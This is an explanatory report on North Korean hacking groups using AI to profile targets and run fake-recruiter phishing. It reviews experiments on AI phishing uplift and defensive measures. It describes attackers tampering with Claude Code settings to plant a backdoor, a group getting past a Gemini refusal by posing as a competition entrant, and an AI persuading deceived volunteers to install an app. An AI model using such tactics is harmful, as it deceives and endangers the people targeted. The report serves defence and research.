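Diamond Sleet is the group in Microsoft's ranking most relevant to UNC2970, because Mandiant found that the two had overlapped in 2022. Microsoft places it at "accelerating", the third of the four stages. IntelFusions reports that Diamond Sleet has built fake telecommunications companies with tailored personas and has attacked the oil and gas sector for the first time since 2023. IntelFusions does not say which parts of this work involved AI.

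Diamond Sleet had apparently left oil and gas companies alone since 2023 when Mandiant caught UNC2970 breaking into a multinational energy company in June 2024. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful about treating the two as the same group. However, the victim may have worked in another part of the energy industry, or Microsoft may have missed the attack or attributed it to a different group. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, Diamond Sleet's place on the scale is only a rough guide to how much AI UNC2970 uses.

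### AI agents and private models

In March, Microsoft found that hackers were not yet using agentic AI on a large scale, but that finding soon needed updating. Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its 8 September update *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and in November it wrote that hackers were increasingly using frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

In the clearest North Korean example, Microsoft saw Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet begin using ARTEX, a free AI system for testing network security, in late October. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, writes that ARTEX had been public only since July. ARTEX divides an attack into steps, selects a tool for each and reports back to the person in charge. By late November, Microsoft had also seen four Chinese groups using it.

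In some cases, ARTEX went from first examining a network to gaining privileged access within minutes. Faisal does not say whether any of these cases involved the North Korean groups. ARTEX makes existing methods of attack faster, which gives defenders less time to notice and respond. Microsoft also stressed that it uses no new methods.

Even after the two groups adopted ARTEX, Microsoft judged that people still directed North Korean operations and that none had become fully autonomous. It had made a similar judgement about hackers in general in March, but by October some groups could automate more of the steps between choosing a target and gaining access.

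According to cyberwarrior76 (2026), in *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the South Korean security company Genians reported on 9 August that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had run language models on its own servers. AI companies cannot read those prompts or close an account when hackers are not using their services, which would make reports like Google's harder to produce. Nobody has independently confirmed Genians' finding. If it is right, the group presumably has to use a weaker model than the leading companies offer, though summarising job advertisements does not require the best one.

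### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and the tampered coding assistants

On 16 November 2026, Google described attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe and tentatively linked them to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, its new name for UNC1069. A year earlier, the group had asked Gemini for Spanish-language excuses.

The attacks began with fake recruiters. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) says their profile pictures contained SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated images. This is firmer evidence of AI use than the speed of Jade Sleet's campaign, because the watermark is in the pictures themselves. The recruiters invited targets to video calls on fake meeting platforms, then persuaded them to run a supposed fix for a technical problem. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route*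 (2026), Google thinks language models probably wrote some of the malicious code that this fix launched.

Once inside, the hackers changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, which the victims' programmers used, in the companies' internal code repositories. When someone next started the assistant, it downloaded a backdoor. The hackers already had enough access to change how the program around the AI model behaved, so they did not need to trick the model into doing anything harmful.

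*North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google considers these attacks an evolution in North Korea's use of generative AI as a weapon. The hackers used AI to invent recruiters and write code, and the AI in the victim's office also gave them something new to tamper with. Google's passage on UNC2970 describes no such tampering.

CoinLab cautions that AI-generated portraits do not show that AI carried out the whole attack. Google has not named the companies or said how much the hackers stole, if anything. EconoTimes treats the automated attack system described in the same November report as a separate discovery. Google established what that system was set up to do but did not confirm that it had done it.

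In November 2025, Google reported that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had used Gemini to write messages and had tried to get code from it, and that the group had separately used deepfakes. By November 2026, Google had found AI-generated portraits and probable AI-written code in the group's intrusions, along with the tampering. Some of the difference may come from better detection, since Google can recognise its own watermark. The group's basic method had changed less. It still got in by persuading a person to trust a stranger and run something on a computer, as UNC2970 had done in 2022.

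None of these findings published after February 2026 mentions UNC2970. Google disabled the group's assets, and it remains unclear whether UNC2970 then returned to Gemini with new accounts, switched to another model or went back to doing its research by hand.

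## Experiments on how much AI profiling helps phishing

Google has not said how much Gemini helped UNC2970, and its five-sentence account has too little detail for outsiders to work it out. Researchers have tested language models on similar tasks, mostly with volunteers and in one case with university staff. None of the experiments involved a fake recruiter, but they give a rough idea of what an attacker gains by having a model do the research.

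### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results or speed that comes from using AI. An attacker might fool a larger share of the people it approaches, or spend fewer hours on each. It can also gain in one way and lose in the other, for example if a model writes worse messages than a person but writes them in seconds.

Uplift also depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. Many studies compare AI-tailored emails with generic ones, which makes sense for criminals who would otherwise send everyone the same email. UNC2970 already had polished personas in 2022 and had tailored its job offers by 2024, with no reported help from AI, so the most useful comparison for this group is between messages tailored by AI and messages tailored by a person.

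### Does more personal detail make people click?

The newest study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), tested how much each extra detail adds. It asked 180 working adults in the United States for their name, employer, job title and duties, plus a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote phishing emails for each participant at four levels of detail. The participants knew the emails were fake and chose what they would do with each one.

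| Details in the email | Would open the link |
|---|---|
| Employer only | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 36.4% |
| Plus duties | 36.3% |
| Plus coworker and shared project | 43.0% |

Only the emails that mentioned a coworker and a project did clearly better than the most basic ones. The smaller increases from job titles and duties could be due to chance. UNC2970's reported searches were about companies, roles and pay, which are closer to job titles and duties. A colleague's name and current project would probably help a fake recruiter more, but they are harder to find in public sources.

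About a third of the participants' comments on personal details gave them as a reason for suspicion, usually because the details were wrong or vague. One email, for example, told a participant to bring lesson plans, which that person never writes. Nearly all the comments on the use of email were also negative, since people expected such requests by phone or in a workplace chat. A recruiter on LinkedIn avoids this problem because people expect to hear from recruiters there.

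The study's main weakness is that people may behave differently in a survey than at work. The participants also supplied the details themselves, so the study did not test whether a model could find them.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) took personal details from public social media posts. One group of participants saw three AI-written emails and another saw three real phishing emails from an archive, each set mixed with two harmless ones. Participants found the AI-written emails less suspicious than the archived phishing emails, but the study measured only their impressions, not whether they clicked.

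*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested emails sent to the real inboxes of 7,741 staff at a German university, as part of the university's security training. For 3,310 people with public information online, a program searched the web for their email addresses, and language models summarised the results and wrote each person a tailored message. About 10 per cent clicked the link, compared with about 4 per cent of those who received a generic email.

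Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, puts the increase at 2.4 times. The higher figure compares different kinds of people, since most recipients of the generic emails had no public information online and were less likely to click.

The study's appendix allows a fairer comparison, limited to people who had public information online. Of the 547 who received a generic email, 32 clicked (about 6 per cent), compared with 330 of the 3,177 who received a tailored one (just over 10 per cent). By this measure, AI tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

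More information did not always help. People with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3 per cent of the time, about half as often as other recipients of tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the models reworded long profiles more heavily and kept fewer of the details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful. This could matter for UNC2970, which approached senior staff in 2024, because such people often have a lot written about them online.

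BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the researchers used simple models and the staff had received training and a warning. The point about the models is sound, but training and warnings probably reduce clicks on generic emails too, so they do not necessarily make the ratio too low. The training was mandatory, so staff could not opt out, and none gave individual consent.

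### AI compared with a skilled person

Czybik and colleagues also compared AI with a person. A senior security researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 randomly chosen staff members and two minutes writing each of them an email. Of the 99 who received the email, 24 clicked, more than twice the rate for AI, even though the researcher and the models worked from the same kind of information. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 34 per cent, but even the low end is well above the AI result.

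However, each click took far less effort with AI. The researcher took almost 12 hours to get 24 clicks. At its click rate, the AI program would have to write to about 230 people to get as many. That would take about three hours of computer time and almost no human work.

An attacker who would accept any account at a university should therefore choose the program. Onyx Sleet, which produced dozens of lure files within minutes, seems to have made a similar choice. But a spy who wants a design that only 20 engineers can open cannot make up for a lower success rate by writing to 200 more people, and each failed attempt may alert the company. UNC2970's targets are often more like these engineers, so it may still be worth using a skilled person.

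An earlier experiment found no difference in success between AI and human phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people they had recruited mainly through universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know these would be phishing. The results first appeared in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) and then in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026).

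| Type of email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they were equally good. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for AI could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. The experts' email was also less personal, offering a research collaboration broad enough to suit many fields, while the AI wrote about each person's own work.

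An error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those, 72 per cent clicked, compared with about 5 of the other 13, or 38 per cent. Without the error, the AI emails might have had a higher click rate than the expert ones.

The two experiments also used different models, which may explain part of the difference in results. Heiding and colleagues wrote their emails with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card.

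Other tests suggest that AI has been catching up. According to SecurityWeek, the security training company Hoxhunt found AI-written spear phishing 31 per cent less effective than its human testers' emails in 2023, but 24 per cent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells protection against such emails, so it has an interest in the result. But IBM also found people slightly ahead in 2023, with click rates of 14 per cent for human-written emails and 11 per cent for AI-written ones. Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the older results probably understate what an attacker could do with AI today.

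### How accurate are the profiles?

A fake recruiter who gets a target's job wrong may lose the target at once. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the AI's profile was accurate and detailed enough in 88 per cent of cases. In another 8 per cent it described the right person but had little useful information, and in 4 per cent it described somebody else. Participants gave their university and field at sign-up, which made them easier to identify, but UNC2970 could get similar clues from a LinkedIn profile.

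*When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find the contact details of computer science professors at ten leading universities. With access to the web, GPT-4o identified 570 professors and found correct email addresses for 95.9 per cent of them, office addresses for 91.2 per cent and phone numbers for 71.4 per cent. The researchers asked for each detail five times and counted it as found if any answer was right. This overstates the model's usefulness to an attacker, who would not know which answer to trust.

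Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused to collect the professors' details, but the models in Heiding and colleagues' experiment never refused to research a participant. UNC2970's routine questions about jobs and pay would give a model even less reason to refuse.

Kim and colleagues also had models write phishing emails to 60 researchers and other professionals, given only each person's email address. In a survey, 46.67 per cent of participants said they would click the link in the most effective type of email. The study's abstract wrongly describes this figure as an increase in the click rate. Web search doubled the share who said they would click for GPT-4o's general-purpose emails. The study did not include emails written by people, so it cannot show whether AI did better than a human attacker.

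All these researchers found AI very cheap.

| Study | Time per person by hand | Time per person or task with AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | 7 minutes, a fixed limit | About 45 seconds of computer time | $0.03 per email |
| Heiding and colleagues | About 34 minutes, of which 23 went on research | Under 3 minutes of human time for checks and corrections, or none | About $0.04 per email |
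| Kim and colleagues | Not measured | About 10 seconds per task | About $0.02 per task |

The times for profiling by hand differ so much because Czybik and colleagues set a strict limit, while Heiding and colleagues tried to gather as much information as their AI tool did. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on only four people, so their 34-minute figure is rough. They also estimate that building their tool took about 260 hours. UNC2970 could avoid most of that work by using Gemini.

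### What applies to UNC2970

The findings on how well models research targets apply to UNC2970 better than those on how often people click. Models can quickly gather mostly accurate information about professionals from public sources, whether the attacker is a student on a research project or a North Korean spy. Defence engineers may be harder to research than professors, though, because universities publish staff pages and defence companies have reasons not to.

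The click rates are much less useful for estimating UNC2970's success rate, which could be higher or lower. Clicking a link takes a second, whereas the group's victims exchanged messages with a recruiter, moved to WhatsApp, opened an archive and ran a program. Each step gives the victim another chance to become suspicious, but the conversation also builds trust that a single email cannot.

The participants also differ from UNC2970's targets. Students and university staff often get emails from strangers about conferences and joint projects, which were common themes in these experiments. Defence engineers are more likely to have been warned about foreign spies, but they may still answer a recruiter, because a good job offer is worth reading even for someone careful with links.

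The experiments also did not test two ways profiling might have helped UNC2970. Google thinks the group was looking for "soft targets", but the researchers chose the recipients themselves, so they did not measure the benefit of using AI to pick easier victims. None of the experiments tested salaries either, for example by sending volunteers the same job offer with a realistic or an implausible salary and comparing the replies.

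### How much time could AI save?

Faster research may save less time overall than it seems to, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose hackers want to approach 100 people. Profiling them takes 50 hours by hand, or half an hour each. With AI it takes 5 hours, or three minutes each, including the time to ask the questions and check the answers. Conversations with the people who reply take 100 hours either way, so the total falls from 150 hours to 105.

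By hand, the whole job takes 150 hours. With AI it takes 105, so the group saves 45 hours, or 30 per cent. AI has made the profiling ten times faster, but profiling was only a third of the work:

saving = share of the work spent on profiling × share of profiling time saved = 1/3 × 9/10 = 30%

Even if AI did the profiling instantly, the saving could not exceed a third.

Half an hour per person is slightly more than the 23 minutes of research that Heiding and colleagues measured. If profiling took only five minutes per person, as in Czybik and colleagues' experiment, it would account for about 8 of 108 hours, and AI could save at most 8 per cent. Longer conversations would also reduce the saving. If they took 300 hours, AI would cut the total from 350 hours to 305, or by 13 per cent. North Korean hackers have sometimes talked to a single researcher for months, so the 300-hour figure may be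 more realistic for the most valuable targets.

Better profiles might create more work for the group, because if they persuade more people to reply, it has more conversations to keep up. It would then save less time but might break into more companies, so hours saved are only part of the uplift.

### If AI also conducts the conversations

The saving grows quickly once AI handles some of the conversation. The table's hours for AI-assisted conversations are also invented. They assume 40 hours for an operator who edits AI-written replies and 10 for one who only supervises.

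| Who does the work | Profiling | Conversations | Total | Time saved | People the group could approach in 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 50 hours | 100 hours | 150 hours | None | 100 |
| AI profiles the targets | 5 hours | 100 hours | 105 hours | 30% | About 143 |
| AI also drafts the replies | 5 hours | 40 hours | 45 hours | 70% | About 333 |
| AI also conducts the conversations | 5 hours | 10 hours | 15 hours | 90% | 1,000 |

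A small experiment suggests that AI can build the necessary trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers, and the human partners 18 per cent. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one called it "a very good listener".

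Recommending an app in a chat is closer to UNC2970's methods than getting a click on an email, since the group also chats with people on WhatsApp and then gets them to run a program. But the conversations were friendly chats that did not involve a job. The human partners had only six hours of training, and they recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, which may have been easier to persuade people to try. An experienced North Korean operator might do better than these partners, and an engineer would probably ask a recruiter harder questions than they would ask a new friend.

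Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from romance scam operations, in which criminals win a victim's affection and then steal their money. They mapped one operation of about 300 people and found that 87 per cent of its staff worked on making contact and building trust. Such an operation would gain much more from automating conversations than from researching victims faster.

All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They mostly used it to translate, polish and draft messages, and none reported that AI ran a whole relationship by itself. The scam operations still gave the final step, taking the victim's money, to their most skilled people. A group like UNC2970 might likewise use AI for the small talk but have a person send the malicious file.

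The only use of AI that Google describes for UNC2970 is profiling, which saves 30 per cent in this example. UNC1069, which used Gemini to write excuses and requests to reschedule meetings, was already closer to the arrangement that saves 70 per cent.

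## How Google and employers can detect and stop such profiling

Google says it disabled the "assets" behind UNC2970's research. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not define the word, but it probably covers accounts and projects, since the February 2026 report mentions disabling both. Projects are the workspaces developers use to connect their software to Gemini. Google also says its DeepMind laboratory used what it learned from such misuse to strengthen Gemini's classifiers and the model itself.

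All of this affects the research stage, before UNC2970 contacts anyone. Employers usually cannot see that stage, but they can make later stages harder.

### What Google's measures do

Disabling an account stops its user from asking more questions, but the user keeps the answers already received. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* pointed out in November 2025 that Google closed accounts after detecting misuse rather than blocking it in real time, so hackers could get something useful first. UNC2970 probably did, since Google describes research that the group carried out, not just attempted.

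In May 2026, Google listed classifiers, protections inside the model and account closures as its defences against misuse of Gemini. A classifier is a program that sorts requests or answers into categories, such as harmless and dangerous. Google can use the result to block an answer or alert an analyst. Building protections into the model usually means training it further to decline certain requests itself, without relying on a classifier.

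Google says the changes enable Gemini to refuse "these types of attacks" in future. It has not specified which requests Gemini will refuse or published a test of Gemini before and after the changes. Refusing UNC2970's profiling questions would inconvenience more people than refusing to write malware, because engineers and genuine recruiters ask the same questions.

### How Google connects an account to a hacking group

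Google's January 2025 report has the most useful public explanation of how Google detects such activity, though the passage is short. For the report, Google matched technical signals from known hackers to activity on its own services. It does not list the signals, but one might be a sign-in to Gemini from a server that a group had used in an earlier break-in.

Google started with known hackers rather than suspicious questions, which avoids many false alarms but could miss a new group or a known one that has replaced all its infrastructure.

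When iTnews asked how Google monitors Gemini, a spokesperson said the company respects users' privacy and listed several protections, including classifiers and the removal of suspicious links. Most of them guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which introduces the white paper Google recommends for further detail, also addresses this problem. Prompt injection targets a model's user, but UNC2970 was itself the user, so these protections do not explain how Google recognised the group.

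Google warns people when it thinks government-backed hackers have targeted their accounts. Google (2017) said it often sends these warnings in batches, after a delay, to protect details of its detection methods. If the warnings went out immediately, hackers might work out which action had exposed them.

### Why a question is weak evidence

Google needs more than the text of a question to detect hostile users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 million people ask Gemini about employers and pay, and 50 of them are hostile. If a filter based only on the text caught 90 per cent of the hostile users and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the others, it would flag 45 hostile users and about 10,000 innocent ones. A real filter would probably do much worse, because hostile and innocent users may type the same words.

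The filter finds 45 of the 50 hostile users. It also flags about 10,000 innocent people, which is 0.1 per cent of the remaining 9,999,950:

share of flagged users who are hostile = 45 ÷ (45 + 10,000) ≈ 0.4%

Only about one flagged user in 223 is hostile. The filter wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of innocent users, but there are 200,000 of them for every hostile one. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than 45 people, or fewer than five in every million innocent users.

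If an analyst spent ten minutes on each flagged account, checking them all would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Google could afford the labour, but its staff would be reading the conversations of 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

Evidence about accounts and infrastructure makes detection much easier. Suppose 60 per cent of hostile users have a technical link to a known hacking group, and one innocent user in 100,000 appears to have one too, perhaps because they use the same commercial service to hide their location.

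| Evidence used | Hostile users found | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | About 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Technical link only | 30 | About 100 | 23% |
| Both | 27 | Probably none | Over 99% |

The last row is based on the assumption that innocent people whose questions look suspicious are no more likely than others to have a misleading technical link. Using both kinds of evidence almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses 23 of the 50 hostile users. The question is therefore still useful, mainly to support a suspicion raised by other evidence.

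Google could instead have Gemini refuse every question the filter flags. That would turn away about 10,000 ordinary people to stop 45 hostile ones, who could look up the same facts with a search engine. Refusing all questions about pay at defence companies would catch more hackers, but it would also turn away every engineer who wanted help negotiating a salary.

Hackers can also learn from a refusal to change their wording. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a Chinese group that was refused help, then got it by claiming to be in a hacking competition. Google noted that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant, and said it was still trying to balance usability and security.

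### What closing accounts cannot prevent

UNC2970 can replace a closed account with a new one. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers were seeking disguised access to AI models.

The group could also switch to another company's model or run one on its own computers, as Kimsuky did to evade monitoring, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. UNC2970 could still read company websites, job advertisements and salary surveys without a model, but it would need more time.

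Closing a group's Gemini account may not be enough to stop it from using AI. Google had disabled UNC1069's account by November 2025, but a year later Google tentatively linked the group to fake recruiters with AI-generated portraits.

Google said in September 2026 that it had disrupted several more campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, according to SecurityBrief. It also said it had used what it observed to improve its models' safety systems.

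### What closures still achieve

When Google closes an account, the hackers lose some time. They have to set up another one, may lose saved work, and risk repeating the same mistake if they do not know how Google found them. This is a nuisance for a state-backed group, but if it happens often, it could cancel out some of the time that AI saves.

What Google learns from an account can be more valuable than closing it. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of a server controlling its malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the TEMP.Zagros campaign beyond Gemini. UNC2970's questions about salaries would reveal less, but the companies and roles it looked up could show where to expect its next fake job offers.

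Google therefore has to decide how long to watch an account before closing it. Closing it at once stops the research, but Google may never learn who the targets are. Google can learn more by waiting, though the hackers continue to benefit in the meantime. Google has not said how long it watched UNC2970 before disabling the group's assets.

Attackers' research can also show Google whom to warn. UNC6418, the group that looked up email accounts with Gemini, soon sent phishing messages to all of them, so a quick warning could have reached the targets first. Google's *Government-backed attack alerts* explains that the company notifies an organisation's administrator when it believes government-backed attackers are trying to get into a user's account. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of Google account users face these attacks, and some alerts are false alarms.

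Google does not tell recipients of these alerts which government it suspects, and an alert does not necessarily mean that the hackers got in. A fake recruiter who uses only LinkedIn and WhatsApp may never touch the target's Google account, and so may not trigger an alert. Google could directly contact the companies that UNC2970 researched, but it has not said whether it did.

Hackers who lose an account with one AI company may move to a competitor, so closing accounts works better if the companies share what they learn, as Anthropic does with industry partners. Google says it works with law enforcement when appropriate.

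### Checking the recruiter

In October 2026, Microsoft published advice on North Korean hackers who use AI. According to IntelFusions' summary, much of it concerns fake applicants. Microsoft advises employers to check whether other accounts use a candidate's phone number or social media profiles, speak to references by phone or video, and be suspicious of anyone who cannot appear on camera across several interviews.

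UNC2970 poses as a recruiter, so its targets need to check who is offering the job. The safest way is to contact the recruiter's supposed employer using a phone number or address that did not come from the recruiter. This interrupts the attack before the hackers send a file.

The target should ask the company the recruiter claims to represent whether the recruiter works there and sent the message. Confirming that the vacancy exists or finding the recruiter's name online is not enough, because UNC2970 has copied real job advertisements and imitated real people on LinkedIn.

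A phone number found through a search engine may also be fake, because some of the hackers' websites in the 2026 Dream Job attacks appeared at the top of search results. A number from an official company register or earlier correspondence is safer. If the whole company is fake, like the three that Jade Sleet invented in June 2026, whoever answers its phone will confirm the lie, so the target needs evidence from outside the company, such as official records or a customer who has dealt with it.

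A video call is weaker evidence of a recruiter's identity than it used to be, because hackers such as UNC1069 have used deepfake videos of real people. A call that the recruiter arranged should not replace a check through a separate channel.

### Handling job files safely

The main warning sign in UNC2970's attacks is a recruiter who sends a program as well as a document. In 2022 the group sent altered copies of TightVNC and PuTTY, and in 2024 it sent an altered PDF reader. A genuine job description should open in software the target already has. If it doesn't, the target can ask the recruiter to paste the text into a message.

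Skills tests are harder to judge because a programmer may expect to run code. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Freelance tech pros beware* that North Korean criminals were using fake recruitment tests to infect freelance technology workers' devices and steal cryptocurrency. Applicants can reduce the danger by taking tests on a separate computer that holds no work files, saved passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. An ordinary personal laptop gives the employer some protection but may still expose the applicant's own money and accounts.

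Employers can also allow only approved programs to run on work computers, which would interrupt the attack when the target opens the file. The check needs to cover a program's components as well as its name, because the hackers altered only one part of the PDF reader they sent in 2024.

IntelFusions reports that Microsoft also recommends Safe Links and Safe Attachments, which check links and attachments for threats. They can catch a malicious job file that arrives in a work inbox, but they are much less useful against files that UNC2970 sends over WhatsApp.

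### Publishing less about staff and projects

Employers can make profiling harder by leaving out details that job advertisements rarely need, such as the name of a sensitive project, the name of the team's manager or the exact security software the company uses. Staff can leave similar details out of their online profiles.

Coworkers' names and current projects are the details to remove first, because only these clearly made emails more persuasive in the experiment by Francia and colleagues. Hiding every job title would make recruitment harder, and the benefit is uncertain. Salaries are also hard to hide, because some places require employers to publish a pay range and other websites collect the figures anyway.

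This is probably the weakest measure for employers. It does not remove old copies of a page, and a company cannot control everything that former staff, suppliers and conference organisers publish. It may still make one target harder to research than another, which matters if the hackers are looking for easy victims.

### Reporting without penalty

People who have been talking to a recruiter may hesitate to tell their employer, especially if they have opened a suspicious file. They may fear looking disloyal as well as careless. An employer can make reporting easier by promising that the security team will not punish them or tell their manager they were considering another job.

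An early report can interrupt the conversation before the hackers send malware. The security team can then warn colleagues who may have heard from the same recruiter. Even after an infection, a report may let the team isolate the computer before the hackers reach other machines, as Mandiant did in July 2022.

Staff who become suspicious of the recruiter should also stop replying. UNC2970 has asked a victim for a screenshot of a security warning, and even that could help the hackers.

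### Measures that work with or without AI

Most of the protection available to employers does not depend on knowing whether UNC2970 used Gemini, another model or a search engine.

| Measure | Step it interrupts | Does it help if the hackers did not use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing AI accounts | Research | No |
| Changing classifiers and models | Research and writing with that company's AI | No |
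| Publishing fewer details | Research and choice of target | Yes |
| Checking the recruiter separately | Contact and building trust | Yes |
| Scanning email links and attachments | Delivery of the lure by email | Yes |
| Refusing supplied programs and restricting what can run | Opening the lure and installing malware | Yes |
| Reporting without penalty | The conversation, or the spread of an infection | Yes |

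AI has weakened the familiar advice to look for bad grammar and awkward phrasing. Google Threat Intelligence Group says language models can largely remove these signs. The advice was already of limited use against UNC2970, because the group took much of its wording from genuine job advertisements. Training should instead teach staff to notice what a recruiter asks them to do, such as moving to WhatsApp or running an unfamiliar program. IntelFusions says the warning signs of North Korean operations still work, but defenders have less time to spot them.
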